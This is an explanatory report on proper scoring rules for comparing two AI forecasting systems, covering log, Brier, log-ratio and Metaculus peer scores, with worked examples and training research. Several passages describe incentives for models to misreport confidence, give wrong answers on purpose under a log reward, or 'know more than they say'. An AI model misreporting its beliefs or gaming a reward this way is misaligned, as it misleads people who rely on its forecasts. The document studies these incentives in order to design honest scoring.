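# Proper scoring rules for comparing the probability forecasts of two AI systems

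## Forecasts, scores and honest reports

A proper scoring rule is a formula that grades probability forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best average grade by reporting the probability it really believes, rather than by exaggerating or hedging. Meteorologists came up with the idea to check weather forecasts. AI researchers now use such rules to compare and train language models that predict real events.

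Suppose two AI systems, A and B, forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. A says 80%, B says 60%, and the bank cuts. A scores higher on this question under any sensible formula because it gave the higher probability to what happened. This is weak evidence that A is the better forecaster. If the true probability of a cut was 60%, B's forecast was exactly right, yet A would still outscore B on six out of ten such questions. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, gives a similar warning, using the example of a forecaster who believes 80% but reports 99%. If the event happens, the exaggerated report scores +99 on the platform's Baseline scale and the sincere one +68. But the forecaster should expect an average of −34 from exaggerating and +28 from reporting sincerely.

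A score can be used to measure which of two systems forecasts better, in order to rely on that system. It can also be used to reward a system, with money or with reinforcement during training, so that its reported probabilities match its own estimates. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews both uses. An improper scoring rule undermines both, even though a finished model cannot adapt to a rule applied later, while training adapts a model to the rule that rewards it.

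### Scoring a single forecaster

A probability forecast covers a list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which happens. It gives each outcome x a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Here a(x) is the probability that A reports for x, b(x) is the probability that B reports, and q(x) is the true probability. For a yes/no event one number is enough, so a alone can stand for A's probability of yes.

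A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. Waghmare and Ziegel note that papers differ on the sign, and that most recent ones treat the score as a penalty. In this report the score is a reward, so higher is better.

A forecaster gets its score only after the event, but it can calculate its expected score beforehand by multiplying the score for each outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. Using the forecaster's own beliefs as the probabilities gives the score it expects to get, while using q gives the average score it will actually get over many such questions.

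The most obvious rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a report of 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus illustrates the flaw in this rule with the question "Will I roll a 6 on this fair die?", for which the right answer is 1/6, or about 17%. The table gives the average score per roll for three reports.

| Rule | Report 5% | Report 1/6 | Report 30% |
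|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to what happened | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Log score | −0.54 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Brier score | −0.153 | −0.139 | −0.157 |

(Metaculus prints −0.51 in the last cell of the log row, because it rounds the logarithm of 0.7 to −0.37 instead of −0.36.)

Under the obvious rule, reporting 5% gives a higher expected payment than reporting the true probability, and reporting 0% raises it further, to 0.83. If A believes the event has probability p and reports a, its expected payment is pa + (1 − p)(1 − a), which is a straight line in a with slope 2p − 1. The best report is therefore 0% when p is below 1/2 and 100% when p is above 1/2. The rule also misranks finished systems whose forecasts it did not influence. If one system always forecasts 0% and another always forecasts the correct 1/6, the rule ranks the first higher over a long run of rolls, and more data makes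 that wrong ranking look more certain.

The scores in the other two rows avoid this problem, because their expected values are highest when the forecast is 1/6. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened, ln a(x). The Brier score is minus the squared distance between forecast and outcome, so it is −(1 − a)² if the event happens and −a² if it doesn't.

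A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief maximises one's expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does. For example, a rule that always pays one dollar is proper but useless, because an honest report earns the same as any other.

### Why the log and Brier scores are proper

Let A believe that a yes/no event has probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, and report a. Its expected log score is

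p ln a + (1 − p) ln(1 − a).

Differentiate with respect to a:

p/a − (1 − p)/(1 − a) = (p − a) / (a(1 − a)).

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends only on p − a. The expected score rises while a is below p and falls when a is above p. So a = p is the only maximum, and the log score is strictly proper.

For the Brier score, the expected value is −p(1 − a)² − (1 − p)a². Its derivative with respect to a is 2(p − a), so the same argument applies. The expected value can also be written as −p(1 − p) − (a − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and A's report can't change it. The second is how much A lowers its expected score by reporting a instead of p.

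The same algebra holds if the true probability q replaces the belief p. It then shows that, over many questions, no forecaster can average a higher score than one that reports the true probabilities. The same property therefore serves both to encourage honest reports and to measure the quality of forecasts.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. In the die table, the log score ranks 30% above 5%, while the Brier score does the reverse. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. By Metaculus' figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. A report of 0% for something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, whereas the Brier score never goes below −1. The choice between the two depends on how bad a confident mistake is for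 the purpose at hand.

The squared score came first, in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier, writing from the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters who were "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of saying what they thought would happen. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952, and John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956. The statistician Leonard Savage tied these rules to the theory of personal probability in a 1971 paper. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the last section of that paper, quotes Savage's definition of an expert as "a mechanism, possibly with human components, generating numbers".

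### What "honest" means for a trained model

A forecasting model fits Savage's definition without the human components. It is less clear what would count as the model's belief, and therefore as an honest report. Researchers have two workable answers.

A report is honest if it matches the probability that the model's information supports. An honest report can still be poorly informed, as Brier's original example shows. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have averaged −0.21 (Brier's figures, halved and negated to fit the convention above), and one who always said 20% would have averaged −0.22. The actual forecasts averaged −0.095, because the forecaster could partly tell wet periods from dry ones. The constant 30% is an honest report from someone who knows only how often it rains.

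*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction exact for a language model that searches a dated news archive before it forecasts. The paper separates the probability supported by the whole archive, the probability supported by the material the model found, and the probability the model reports. Under a strictly proper score, the expected shortfall from the best possible forecast is the sum of an information gap between the first two and a reporting gap between the last two. Suppose the archive supports 90%, but the model missed the key article and what it read supports 60%. If it reports 60%, it is honest but badly informed. A score computed from its reports alone shows only the total shortfall.

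Training can create a reporting gap when the reward doesn't depend on the stated probability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied the usual way of training models to reason, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with the one-dollar rule, the reward for a given answer is the same whatever confidence the model states. A model they trained this way on multi-step factual questions had an average gap of 0.37 between its stated confidence and its success rate. When they added a Brier term to the reward, the gap fell to 0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

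In that setting the log score would have been a bad replacement for the Brier score, because the model chooses the answer whose confidence is then scored. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, correctness plus the Brier term averages p − p(1 − p) = p², so a likelier answer always scores higher on average. With a log term, an honest fifty-fifty answer averages about −0.19, while an answer that is sure to be wrong, reported at 0%, scores 0, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose. The log score doesn't create this incentive when two systems forecast the same fixed list of events, because neither can choose what it is scored on.

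Training can distort even a strictly proper reward. A common method has the model produce a group of forecasts for the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the spread of the scores. Ye and colleagues prove that the subtraction is harmless but the division changes which forecast training favours. To find the new target, their formula divides each outcome's probability by the spread of scores under that outcome, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the correct forecast is 80% and the model's reports cluster tightly around it. Under either the log or the Brier rule, scores then vary about four times as much when the outcome is no as when it is yes, and for large groups the formula gives a target of roughly 94%. When they restored the division in their experiments, the probability scores got worse but the accuracy of the top pick hardly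 changed, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Strict propriety also determines only which report is best, and training stops before the model reaches it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one model under five strictly proper rules, using the same questions and settings. On 965 new questions, the version trained on the log score had the best log score and the version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, but the margins were tiny (−0.1648 against −0.1653 on Brier). The version trained on a rule that puts most of its weight on errors near 50% did clearly worse, at −0.1731. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so the small differences may well be noise.

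The second answer is that an honest report is the probability the model would act on. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models have such a probability. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, and these included the same choice worded in different ways. For example, for a model that maximises its average payoff, "act if the probability is above 33%" is equivalent to a bet that wins two points or loses one.

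Smolin and Wilder inferred a single hidden number per case from some of a model's answers, then used it to predict the rest. This worked well for highly capable models. In the best of them, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less consistent. Their threshold for acting shifted with the wording, and it was often higher for placing a bet than for making the equivalent choice. Smolin and Wilder don't rule out that this difference may be caution about betting. Still, a stated 60% from a weak model is a poor guide to what it will do.

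*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test for reports that leave out something the model knows. Models whose actions track the truth better than their stated probabilities can account for must "know more than they say", so they fail the test. Passing isn't enough, since an agent that acts at random and reports random numbers would pass. A sensible agent should also become more likely to act as its probability rises.

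A score can measure the quality of a forecast even if the report is not honest, because it is computed from the probability the system reported, whether or not the system believes it. A user who will rely on that probability needs to know how good it is. Honesty matters when the score is used as a reward, or when someone wants to infer from a bad score that the system lacks knowledge.

### The ratio of two forecasts

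We can compare A and B on one question by dividing A's probability for the outcome by B's, which gives the likelihood ratio, r(x) = a(x)/b(x). In the interest rate example, the ratio is 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 if the bank cuts and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 if it doesn't. A ratio above 1 means that A gave a higher probability than B to what happened.

The log-ratio score is ln r(x) = ln a(x) − ln b(x), which is A's log score minus B's. The difference in Brier scores can't be calculated from the ratio alone. Forecasts of 80% and 60% for an event that happens have the same ratio as forecasts of 8% and 6%, but the Brier difference is 0.12 in the first case and about 0.04 in the second. With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score also depends on how a forecaster spread its probability over the outcomes that didn't happen. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) describes the log score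 as essentially the only proper rule that uses nothing except the probability given to the actual outcome.

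## Computing the log-ratio score for two systems

Scoring A and B on one question takes four steps:

1. Write down the question, the possible outcomes, the source that will settle it, and how much it will count in any total.
2. Collect a forecast from each system at the same time, before either can see the other's.
3. Wait for the outcome.
4. Divide A's probability for what happened by B's, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by 100.

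The multiplication only makes the numbers easier to read. B's score is A's with the sign reversed, so only one of them needs to be reported. Both systems should forecast at the same time, because a system that answers a day later has an extra day of news, and the score doesn't separate that advantage from skill. In Metaculus's tournaments for forecasting bots, each question stays open for an hour and a half, and only the forecast in place when it closes counts.

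In the interest rate example, A says 80% and B says 60%.

| | Bank cuts | Bank doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|
| A's log score × 100 | −22.3 | −160.9 |
| B's log score × 100 | −51.1 | −91.6 |
| Log-ratio score | +28.8 | −69.3 |

A gains 28.8 points if the bank cuts and loses 69.3 if it doesn't. If the true probability of a cut is q, A's average over many such questions is 28.77q − 69.31(1 − q). This is zero when q is 69.31/98.08, or about 70.7%, so A outscores B on average only if q is higher than that. A averages +9.2 points per question if its forecast of 80% is right, and −10.5 if B's forecast of 60% is right.

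The break-even point is slightly above 70%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. At a true chance of 70%, each system is off by ten percentage points, but A still averages −0.7 because the log score penalizes a forecast slightly more for being ten points too close to certainty than for being ten points too far from it.

### Why honesty is A's best policy

Suppose A believes the probability of a cut is p and reports a, while B reports b. A's expected score, before multiplying by 100, is

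p ln a + (1 − p) ln(1 − a) − [p ln b + (1 − p) ln(1 − b)].

The bracket doesn't contain a, so it subtracts the same amount whatever A reports. The remaining term is A's ordinary log score, which is highest when a = p. B's forecast therefore affects A's expected score, but not what A should report.

Reporting its true belief is A's best choice even if A doesn't know b or thinks B is much better informed. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) defines honesty strictly enough to cover a forecaster who thinks its rival is perfect. Suppose A believes 80%, and is also sure that B has seen the bank's decision and will give 99% to the correct outcome. A expects to lose 49.0 points by reporting 80%, compared with 53.5 by reporting 90% and 51.6 by reporting 70%, so 80% is still its best report.

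The argument assumes that the bracket stays fixed when A changes its report, which is false if B sees A's forecast and adjusts to it. Suppose B's own estimate is 60% and B moves halfway towards whatever A reports. If A honestly reports 80%, B reports 70%, and A's expected score is 2.6 points. If A instead reports about 74.5%, B's forecast rises less and A's expected score increases to 3.2. If B simply copies A, every report scores zero, so the score gives A no reason to report honestly.

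Hiding only one of the forecasts isn't enough. If A sees B's forecast but B doesn't see A's, b is still fixed when A reports, so A should report honestly. But B has a reason to distort its report, because its report changes A's.

The question's weight must not depend on the forecasts or on the outcome. Suppose an operator decides afterwards that questions that resolved yes were more interesting, and counts them w times as much as the others. A's best report is then

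a = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 2, a system that believes the probability is 60% should report 75%. Weights can differ between questions as long as the operator sets them in advance. Metaculus, for example, typically changes a question's weight when its outcome is highly correlated with those of other questions in the same tournament.

A platform can introduce outcome-dependent weights by accident. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts whether they will lose their job this year. There is a 20% chance that Alex fails a review this week and loses the job at once. Otherwise, there is a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and, if Alex survives the review, 5% for the other 51 weeks. If the platform averages the score only over the time the question was open, this week's forecast gets full weight when Alex loses the job now, but only 1/52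 of the weight when the question runs all year. Alex can then get an expected score of +68 on the platform's Baseline scale by forecasting 99% this week, compared with +36 for the honest forecasts. Metaculus fixes this by still including the remaining weeks in the average after an early resolution, each with a score of zero. The expected score is then +56 for the honest strategy and +48 for the 99% strategy. Subtracting a rival's score would not have fixed the problem, because it changes the scores of both strategies by the same amount.

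A's report must also have no effect on the event itself, which is a real worry when people act on the forecasts.

Finally, A must aim for the highest expected score. A system that weighs losses more heavily than gains will shift its report towards its guess of B's, because matching B guarantees a score of zero. A system whose only goal is to finish ahead of B often does best by exaggerating. For a trained model, this means that training must push towards a higher average reward. A training method can fail this condition even when the reward is proper, as Ye and colleagues showed for dividing by the spread of scores.

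### The general scheme and its use on Metaculus

The two-system score is a special case of a scheme for any number of forecasters, which Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) set out in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. They wanted payments that treat all forecasters alike, induce honest reports and reward the better predictors. Their solution was to pay each forecaster its own score minus the average score of all the others:

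payment to i = S(i) − [sum of S(j) over the other forecasters] / (n − 1).

Here n is the number of forecasters and S is any proper scoring rule. The payments add up to zero because each forecaster's score is added in full to its own payment, and 1/(n − 1) of it is subtracted from each of the other n − 1 payments. Unless an organiser adds a subsidy, the forecasters are only paying each other.

With two forecasters, A receives S(A) − S(B), which is the log-ratio score when S is the log score. The difference in Brier scores is also zero-sum and rewards honesty, so the log-ratio score is not the only score with these two properties.

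It matters that the scheme subtracts scores instead of dividing each forecaster's score by everyone's total, which would also produce shares of a fixed pot. Witkowski and colleagues show that dividing spoils the incentive to report honestly. The total can differ between outcomes, so dividing by it is another way of giving outcomes unequal weights. They also note that Kilgour and Gerchak treated the rivals' reports as constants in their original argument, and they extend it to rivals whose reports are correlated with the outcome.

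The training method described earlier, which subtracts a group's average score, gives nearly the same result as Kilgour and Gerchak's payment. Its average includes the forecast's own score, which theirs leaves out, so for a group of G forecasts the result is exactly their payment multiplied by 1 − 1/G. Ye and colleagues find the same factor. On average, the subtraction multiplies the length of the training step by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged.

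Metaculus calls this scheme the peer score. It uses the log score as S and multiplies the result by 100. Suppose a third system, C, had forecast 50% in the interest rate example, and the bank cut rates.

| System | Forecast | Log score × 100 | Average of the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −22.3 | −60.2 | +37.9 |
| B | 60% | −51.1 | −45.8 | −5.3 |
| C | 50% | −69.3 | −36.7 | −32.6 |

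A's peer score is the average of its log-ratio scores against B (+28.8) and C (+47.0). It therefore depends on who else took part, and a system can raise its peer score by competing against weaker systems. The gap between two systems' peer scores on the same question is more useful because it equals their log-ratio score multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of systems. Anyone who has only the peer scores can therefore recover the direct comparison. Here the gap between A and B is 43.2 points, and two thirds of that is 28.8, A's log-ratio score against B.

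The peer score also equals 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to the geometric mean of the others' probabilities. This differs slightly from a log-ratio score against a pooled forecast, because the geometric means can add up to less than 100%. For B and C, they are 54.8% for a cut and 44.7% for no cut, a total of 99.5%. Rescaling them to 100% gives a pooled forecast that would beat the average of B's and C's scores by half a point whatever happened. A positive peer score therefore means that a system beat the others' average score, which is easier than beating their pooled forecast.

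The head-to-head score is a peer score between only two participants. For a yes/no question that resolves yes, it is 100 × ln(a/b), the same score worked out above. It uses the two forecasts in place at one fixed time, whereas ordinary peer scores are averaged over the life of the question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) uses it to compare a team of professional forecasters with a team of bots.

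A betting analogy makes the points more concrete. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* compares forecasters in Kilgour and Gerchak's scheme to Kelly bettors, who bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Suppose a bookmaker sets odds from B's probabilities and takes no margin, so that a dollar on outcome x pays 1/b(x) if x occurs. A gambler who spreads a dollar over the outcomes according to A's probabilities ends up with a(x)/b(x). That is $1.33 if the bank cuts and 50 cents if it doesn't, and the log-ratio score is 100 times the logarithm of that amount.

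Both systems have a reason to bet, since by their own estimates A expects to win 9.2 points and B expects to win 10.5. Their winnings always sum to zero, so at least one estimate is wrong. Pennock, Syrgkanis and Vaughan point out in *Bounded Rationality in Wagering Mechanisms* that Kilgour and Gerchak's guarantees assume forecasters never revise their beliefs when an opponent is keen to bet. A fully rational forecaster in A's position would take B's willingness as a sign that B knows something A doesn't, and might decline.

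Requiring both systems to answer every question avoids this problem. If they can skip questions, the score can discourage honest forecasts as well as participation. Suppose B is twice as likely to enter when the answer is going to be yes. A's forecast is scored only when B enters, so yes outcomes effectively count double, and A should again report 75% when it believes 60%. Pennock and colleagues prove that, in their model, an honest report is best for anyone who enters if the opponents' decisions to take part don't depend on their private information.

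### Forecasts of zero, and limits on extreme forecasts

If A gives 0% to something that then happens and B gives it more than 0%, A's log-ratio score is minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts can make up for it. If both give it 0%, the ratio is 0/0 and the score is undefined. This is a realistic possibility with AI systems. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that the confidence levels AI agents state in words or numbers often cluster near 95% or 100%.

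The log score's harsh penalty can be useful. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, because it gives forecasters a strong reason to think before claiming that something is nearly impossible. But a comparison is of little use if one question can decide it regardless of all the others, so most operators limit the penalty.

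Metaculus restricts yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The largest possible ratio is 99.9/0.1 = 999, and 100 × ln 999 is about 691, so no single question can move the score by more than 691 points in either direction. (An older version of its FAQ gives 996, which is 100 × log₂ 999.) *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* uses a looser limit of one in a million, which would allow scores of up to 1,382.

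The choice of limit can change which system wins. Suppose that A forecasts 100% and B forecasts 80% on each of 40 questions, and the answer is yes to 39 of them. With the limit at 0.1%, A gains about 22 points on each of the 39 and loses 530 on the other, so its total is +337. With the limit at one in a million, A loses 1,221 points on that one question, and its total is −350. An operator should therefore fix the limit before seeing any results.

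Limiting the forecasts also makes it easier to bet money on the score. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) extends Kilgour and Gerchak's scheme to forecasters with different stakes. It requires a score between 0 and 1 so that nobody can lose more than their stake. The plain log score doesn't meet this requirement because its losses are unbounded. With forecasts restricted to 0.1%–99.9%, the log-ratio score divided by 691 always lies between −1 and 1. For a one-dollar stake in the interest rate example, A would win about 4 cents or lose about 10.

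The effect of a limit on honest reporting depends on how the operator applies it. If the platform refuses forecasts below 0.1%, a system that believes the probability is 0.01% should report 0.1%, because its expected score improves as its forecast approaches its true belief, and 0.1% is the closest forecast allowed. Readers then have to take 0.1% to mean "0.1% or less". A system whose belief is within the limits should still report that belief.

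Suppose instead that the platform accepts any forecast but moves it to the nearest limit before computing the score, so that 0% counts as 0.1% and 100% as 99.9%. A system that believes 0.01% then gets the same score for every report from 0% to 0.1%. Reporting its true belief still maximizes its expected score, but so does any other report in that range, which makes the rule proper but not strictly proper.

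A third version looks almost identical but isn't proper. It raises the probability of the actual outcome to 0.1% if it was lower, but leaves the rest of the forecast alone, so a report of 100% still gets full credit when it is right. Ye and colleagues give a short counterexample. Suppose A believes that the probability of no is δ, with δ below 0.1%. If the answer is no, reporting 100% yes and reporting honestly get the same score, because the floor applies to both. If the answer is yes, reporting 100% scores ln 1 = 0, while reporting honestly scores ln(1 − δ), which is slightly negative. A therefore gets a higher expected score by reporting 100% yes than by reporting honestly.

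The incentive to claim certainty extends somewhat beyond the floor. For small δ, claiming certainty raises the expected score above that of an honest report by roughly δ − δ ln(δ/0.001), which is positive until δ reaches about 0.27%. A system whose true belief is above roughly 99.73% therefore maximizes its expected score by reporting 100%. The advantage is at most about a tenth of a point per question, so it hardly affects a comparison of finished systems. It matters more in training, where it rewards a model for rounding up to certainty. Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which needs no floor, as the reward in their main experiments.

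Mistakes in recording outcomes have the opposite effect. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) report error rates of 1–5% when an AI search system resolved automatically generated questions, and show that such errors can make it better to report a less extreme forecast than the true probability. Suppose the operator records the wrong answer 2% of the time. An event with a true probability of 99.9% is then recorded as a yes only 97.9% of the time. If A reports 99.9% and B reports 97.9%, A loses to B by an average of 4.4 points per question, even though A is right about the event. The log score still rewards honest forecasts, but of the recorded answer rather than the event. When extreme forecasts decide a comparison, their outcomes are worth checking by hand.

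### Multiple-choice and numeric questions

With more than two outcomes, the score is still 100 times the logarithm of a(x)/b(x), where x is the option that happened. If A gives three options 50%, 30% and 20%, and B gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, A scores +22.3 if the first option happens, −28.8 if the second does, and 0 if the third does.

A still maximizes its expected score by reporting honestly. If A moves a small amount of probability from option y to option x, its expected log score changes at the rate p(x)/a(x) − p(y)/a(y). As long as these two ratios differ, A can improve by moving probability towards the option with the larger one. It can't improve once the ratio is the same for every option. Since p and a both add up to 1, that ratio must be 1, so a = p. As before, B's forecast doesn't affect which report is best for A.

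The operator has to fix the list of options in advance, because how the possibilities are divided affects the score. Suppose A gives two options 30% and 20%, and B gives them 10% and 40%. A scores +109.9 if the first happens and −69.3 if the second happens. If the operator had merged the two into one option, both systems would have given it 50%, and the score would have been zero in either case.

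Raising a tiny probability to the minimum allowed requires lowering the others so that the forecast still adds up to 1. Otherwise, the result is the improper floor that Ye and colleagues describe.

For a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a price, a forecast is a curve called a probability density. The area under the curve between two values is the probability that the answer falls between them. No single value has a probability above zero, so the score uses the height of each curve at the true answer:

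log-ratio score = 100 × ln(height of A's curve / height of B's curve).

Suppose A forecasts the price of a gallon of petrol with a bell curve centred on $4.05 with a standard deviation of 10 cents, and B uses one centred on $4.00 with a standard deviation of 20 cents. If the price is $4.10, both curves are near their peaks, but A's is about twice as high because it is half as wide, so A scores about +69. If the price is $4.40, A's curve is almost zero there and A scores −343. Forecasting a number with a narrow curve is like giving a yes-or-no event a probability near 0% or 100%.

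Measuring the price in cents instead of dollars divides the height of every curve by 100. This shifts each system's log score but doesn't change the log-ratio score, because both curves shrink by the same factor.

A density can be practically zero at the true answer, so numeric questions need limits too. Metaculus adds 0.01 to the height of every density curve, on a scale where a uniform forecast over the range has a height of about 1. It also caps the height at about 35. According to the documentation for programs that submit forecasts to Metaculus, a forecast consists of 201 numbers, each giving the probability that the answer lies below a certain point. Each number must exceed the one before by at least 0.00005, which is equivalent to a minimum height of 0.01. These limits restrict what a system may submit, so the system still has an incentive to report honestly within them. If the answer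 falls above or below the range, the platform compares the total probability that each system put on that side.

Yes/no and numeric questions may be scored on different scales, so the scale is worth checking before combining them. With heights between 0.01 and 35, the formula above gives scores of up to about 816 points, but Metaculus lists a maximum of 408 for numeric questions, apparently because it halves numeric scores, as it does on its Baseline scale.

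Numeric questions also gave some bots an advantage that had nothing to do with forecasting. Suppose a question asks for a count between 0 and 20, and the platform treats the answer as a continuous quantity with 200 small steps, about ten for each whole number. A and B give the same probability to every count, including 10% to 7. B draws a smooth curve, which spreads the 10% over everything from 6.5 to 7.5. A puts all of it into the one step that contains 7 and treats every other whole number the same way, so its curve is a row of spikes. If the answer is 7, A's curve is ten times as high as B's at that point, and A scores about +230. A would get the same bonus for any other answer.

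Several bot makers worked this out. They could submit all 201 numbers directly, while human forecasters had to shape their curves by clicking on a screen. One affected question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, with a range of 0 to 150. That range has only about 1.3 steps per aircraft, so by the same arithmetic the spikes could add at most about 28 points, or 14 after halving. That is still large compared with the 0.26 points per question by which the professionals led the bots in Wilson's comparison.

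An airline can't take delivery of 7.4 aircraft, so the spikes represented the bots' actual probabilities more accurately than a smooth curve would have, and a proper score rewarded them for it. But this meant the score depended on the ability to draw spikes as well as the ability to forecast deliveries.

Metaculus dealt with this by converting such questions to discrete ones, where each whole number is an outcome with its own probability. In the example above, A and B both give 10% to 7, so the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. Spikes bring no advantage because there is no space between the whole numbers to take probability from. The flat layer becomes a minimum probability for each outcome, which Metaculus sets at 0.01 divided by the number of possible outcomes within the range. Using discrete outcomes also makes sense for any figure that its publisher rounds, such as an unemployment rate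 given to a tenth of a percentage point.

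## When the expected score difference is nonnegative

In the interest rate example, A scores an average of 9.2 points per question more than B if the true probability of a cut is 80%, and 10.5 points less if it is 60%. Both differences follow from the same identity, which holds for every proper score.

Take any proper score and average it under the true probabilities q. No report gets a higher average than q itself, because that is what proper means. Any other report may lose something, and the amount it loses is the divergence belonging to that score:

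D(q, a) = expected score of reporting q − expected score of reporting a.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when a = q. Under a strictly proper score it is zero only then. When we subtract B's expected score from A's, the expected score of q cancels, which leaves

A's expected lead = D(q, b) − D(q, a).

So A's expected lead is nonnegative exactly when A's forecast is at least as close to the truth as B's, measured by that score's divergence. If A reports q, A's divergence is zero and its expected lead is D(q, b), which can't be negative whatever B reports.

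For the log score, the divergence is

D(q, a) = sum over x of q(x) ln [q(x)/a(x)],

which is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For the Brier score on a yes/no event, it is the squared distance (q − a)². The table applies both to forecasts of 80% and 60%, with the KL divergences multiplied by 100.

| True chance of a cut | KL from truth to A (80%) | KL from truth to B (60%) | A's lead, log | A's lead, Brier |
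|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.47 | 0 | −10.47 | −0.04 |
| 70% | 2.82 | 2.16 | −0.66 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 9.15 | +9.15 | +0.04 |
| 90% | 3.67 | 22.63 | +18.96 | +0.08 |

The cancellation is useful because nobody knows q for a real event. One system's average score depends on both its errors and the uncertainty of the events. A system that correctly assigns 50% to coin tosses averages −0.25 on the Brier score, while one that assigns 10% to events with a true chance of 2% averages a better −0.026, even though its forecasts are five times the true chance. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues warn against comparing Brier scores across question sets with different base rates. When both systems answer the same questions, the uncertainty of the events cancels in the difference between their scores.

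However, the difference does not show how large either divergence is. A 5-point lead for A could mean that A's forecasts are perfect and B's are slightly off, or that both are very poor and B's are slightly worse.

Over a list of questions, A's expected lead is the average of its expected leads on the individual questions, so A can be ahead even if B was closer to the true chance on most of them. Suppose ten events each have a true chance of 50%. On nine of them, A forecasts 45% and B forecasts 50%, which lowers A's expected score by about half a point per question. On the tenth, A forecasts 50% and B forecasts 90%, which lowers B's expected score by 51 points. A's expected average lead is then 4.7 points.

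### Where the divergences come from

A picture helps here. For a yes/no event, draw the expected score of a fixed report as q runs from 0 to 1. It is a straight line from the score for no to the score for yes. Now draw the best expected score anyone could get at each q. This is a curve G(q) that bends upwards, and the line for a report of 80% touches it at q = 80% and lies below it everywhere else. The divergence D(q, a) is the vertical gap at q between the curve and A's line:

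D(q, a) = G(q) − G(a) − G′(a)(q − a).

A gap of this kind is a Bregman divergence. The Brier score has G(q) = −q(1 − q), and the log score has G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). McCarthy and Savage found that the construction also works in reverse, so the tangent lines of any curve that bends upwards define a proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel review the general version, which also covers numeric questions. One score they discuss for those is the continuous ranked probability score, popular in meteorology, which adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the answer be below t?". Its divergence is the area under the squared gap between two cumulative probability curves.

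A's expected lead over B is the gap between two of these straight lines, which cross exactly once, between the two forecasts. For forecasts of 80% and 60%, they cross at the 70.7% break-even point found earlier under the log score and at exactly 70% under the Brier score. If the true chance is 70.3%, A therefore has the higher expected Brier score and B has the higher expected log score.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, which is why the table above has 9.15 for one mistake and 10.47 for the reverse. It is also the only f-divergence that comes from a proper score.

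### Why both systems expect to win

The identity holds for any distribution in place of q, including A's own belief. If A reports its belief, its divergence from that belief is zero, so its expected lead over B under that belief is D(a, b). Likewise, if B reports its belief, its expected lead over A under that belief is D(b, a). Both expected leads are positive whenever the forecasts differ.

Lad and Sanfilippo (2018), in *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions*, prove this and note that the two expected leads add up to a known quantity, the symmetric divergence that the statistician Solomon Kullback used to measure how easily data can tell two distributions apart. For the log score it is

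sum over x of [a(x) − b(x)] × [ln a(x) − ln b(x)].

In the interest rate example it comes to 19.6 points, the sum of 9.2 and 10.5 before rounding. Their theorem uses a "total" log score, which also adds the logarithm of 1 − a(x) for each outcome x that didn't happen. On a yes/no question this doubles the log score, and the same argument covers the ordinary log score.

Since both forecasters always expect to win, Lad and Sanfilippo propose a different comparison. They define a forecaster's net gain as its score minus the score it expected. B, at 60%, expects a log score of −67.3. It gets −51.1 if the bank cuts and −91.6 if it doesn't, so its net gain is +16.2 or −24.3. B values this at zero, because it is a fair bet at 60%. A thinks the chance is 80% and values the same bet at +8.1. Likewise, A values its own net gain at zero, but B expects it to be negative and would take the other side.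 Lad and Sanfilippo therefore suggest that each forecaster receive the other's net gain, or the negative of that gain if the recipient prefers, scaled to allow for the riskiness of each bet.

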